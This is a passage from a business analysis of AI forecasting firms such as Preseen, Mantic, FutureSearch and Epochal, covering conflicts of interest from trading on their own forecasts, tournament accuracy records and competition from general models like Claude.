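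Agarwal doesn't mention whether Preseen trades on its own forecasts or, if it does, what rules it follows. Clients would naturally ask, because one of Preseen's founders reportedly made his money by trading on forecasts. FutureSearch sells forecasts and also trades, so its clients should ask the same thing.

In this example, Preseen has a reason to sell its forecasts because it doesn't have enough money to make the most of them by trading. If Summer put his entire $1.9 million into the position, he could expect to earn about $14,000. The fund with $250 million could expect to earn $1.9 million, so it could pay Preseen several times what Summer would have made and still keep most of the profit.

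A fund can partly protect itself. It could require a contract that bans Preseen and its staff from trading on anything related to the fund's questions. It could also hide its intentions by asking fifty questions when it plans to trade on two. At FutureSearch's price of $8 a question, the extra 48 would cost $384.

### Competitors and general models

Preseen isn't clearly more accurate than its closest competitors:

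| Company | What it offers | Public evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preseen | Probabilities with regular updates, and conditional forecasts | Second and fifth in the spring 2026 bot tournament, third in the spring Metaculus Cup |
| Mantic | Conditional and ordinary forecasts, and research on training forecasting models | Fourth in the spring bot tournament, fourth in the fall 2025 Cup |
| FutureSearch | Conditional and ordinary forecasts, through its own app or inside Claude | Published tests on past questions, and trading profits it reports itself |
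| Epochal | A tool for training agents on the past web | None found in the 2026 contests above |

Mantic is the closest match, since it has a similar record in the same contests. PredictionDesk reported Mantic's fourth place in the fall Cup under the headline *An AI just beat 99% of human traders*. The headline overstates the result, because the contest had about 500 entrants, many of whom probably answered few questions, and none of them were trading.

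FutureSearch is harder to compare because its bot answered too few questions in the spring tournament to place high, and no outsider has confirmed its trading results, which makes them weaker evidence for an investor. Its forecasts are easy to buy, though, because a customer who already uses Claude can ask for one in a sentence.

Epochal is the newest of the four. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, describes its main tool, Time Portal, which lets AI agents browse the web as it was in the past. An agent could use it to practice on old questions without seeing the answers. If Time Portal works well, any archive of old web pages Preseen has will give it less of an advantage, except for pages nobody else saved.

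General models may be a bigger threat than any of these companies. Agarwal wrote in July that human forecasters would stay ahead of AI for perhaps another year or two, and that Preseen would be ready when AI overtook them. But Wilson found that the best bots, as a team, had nearly caught up by that summer, and Preseen's was one of many in that group. Alexander expects ChatGPT and Claude to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Preseen can also build on better models, but clients will pay extra only if its data and software keep adding to what those models can do alone.

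A fund could check this during a pilot by sending every question to both Preseen and Claude. If the two were equally accurate after several hundred questions, the fund could save Preseen's subscription fee. It also shouldn't expect much of an edge from either, since Claude's other users could get equally accurate forecasts.
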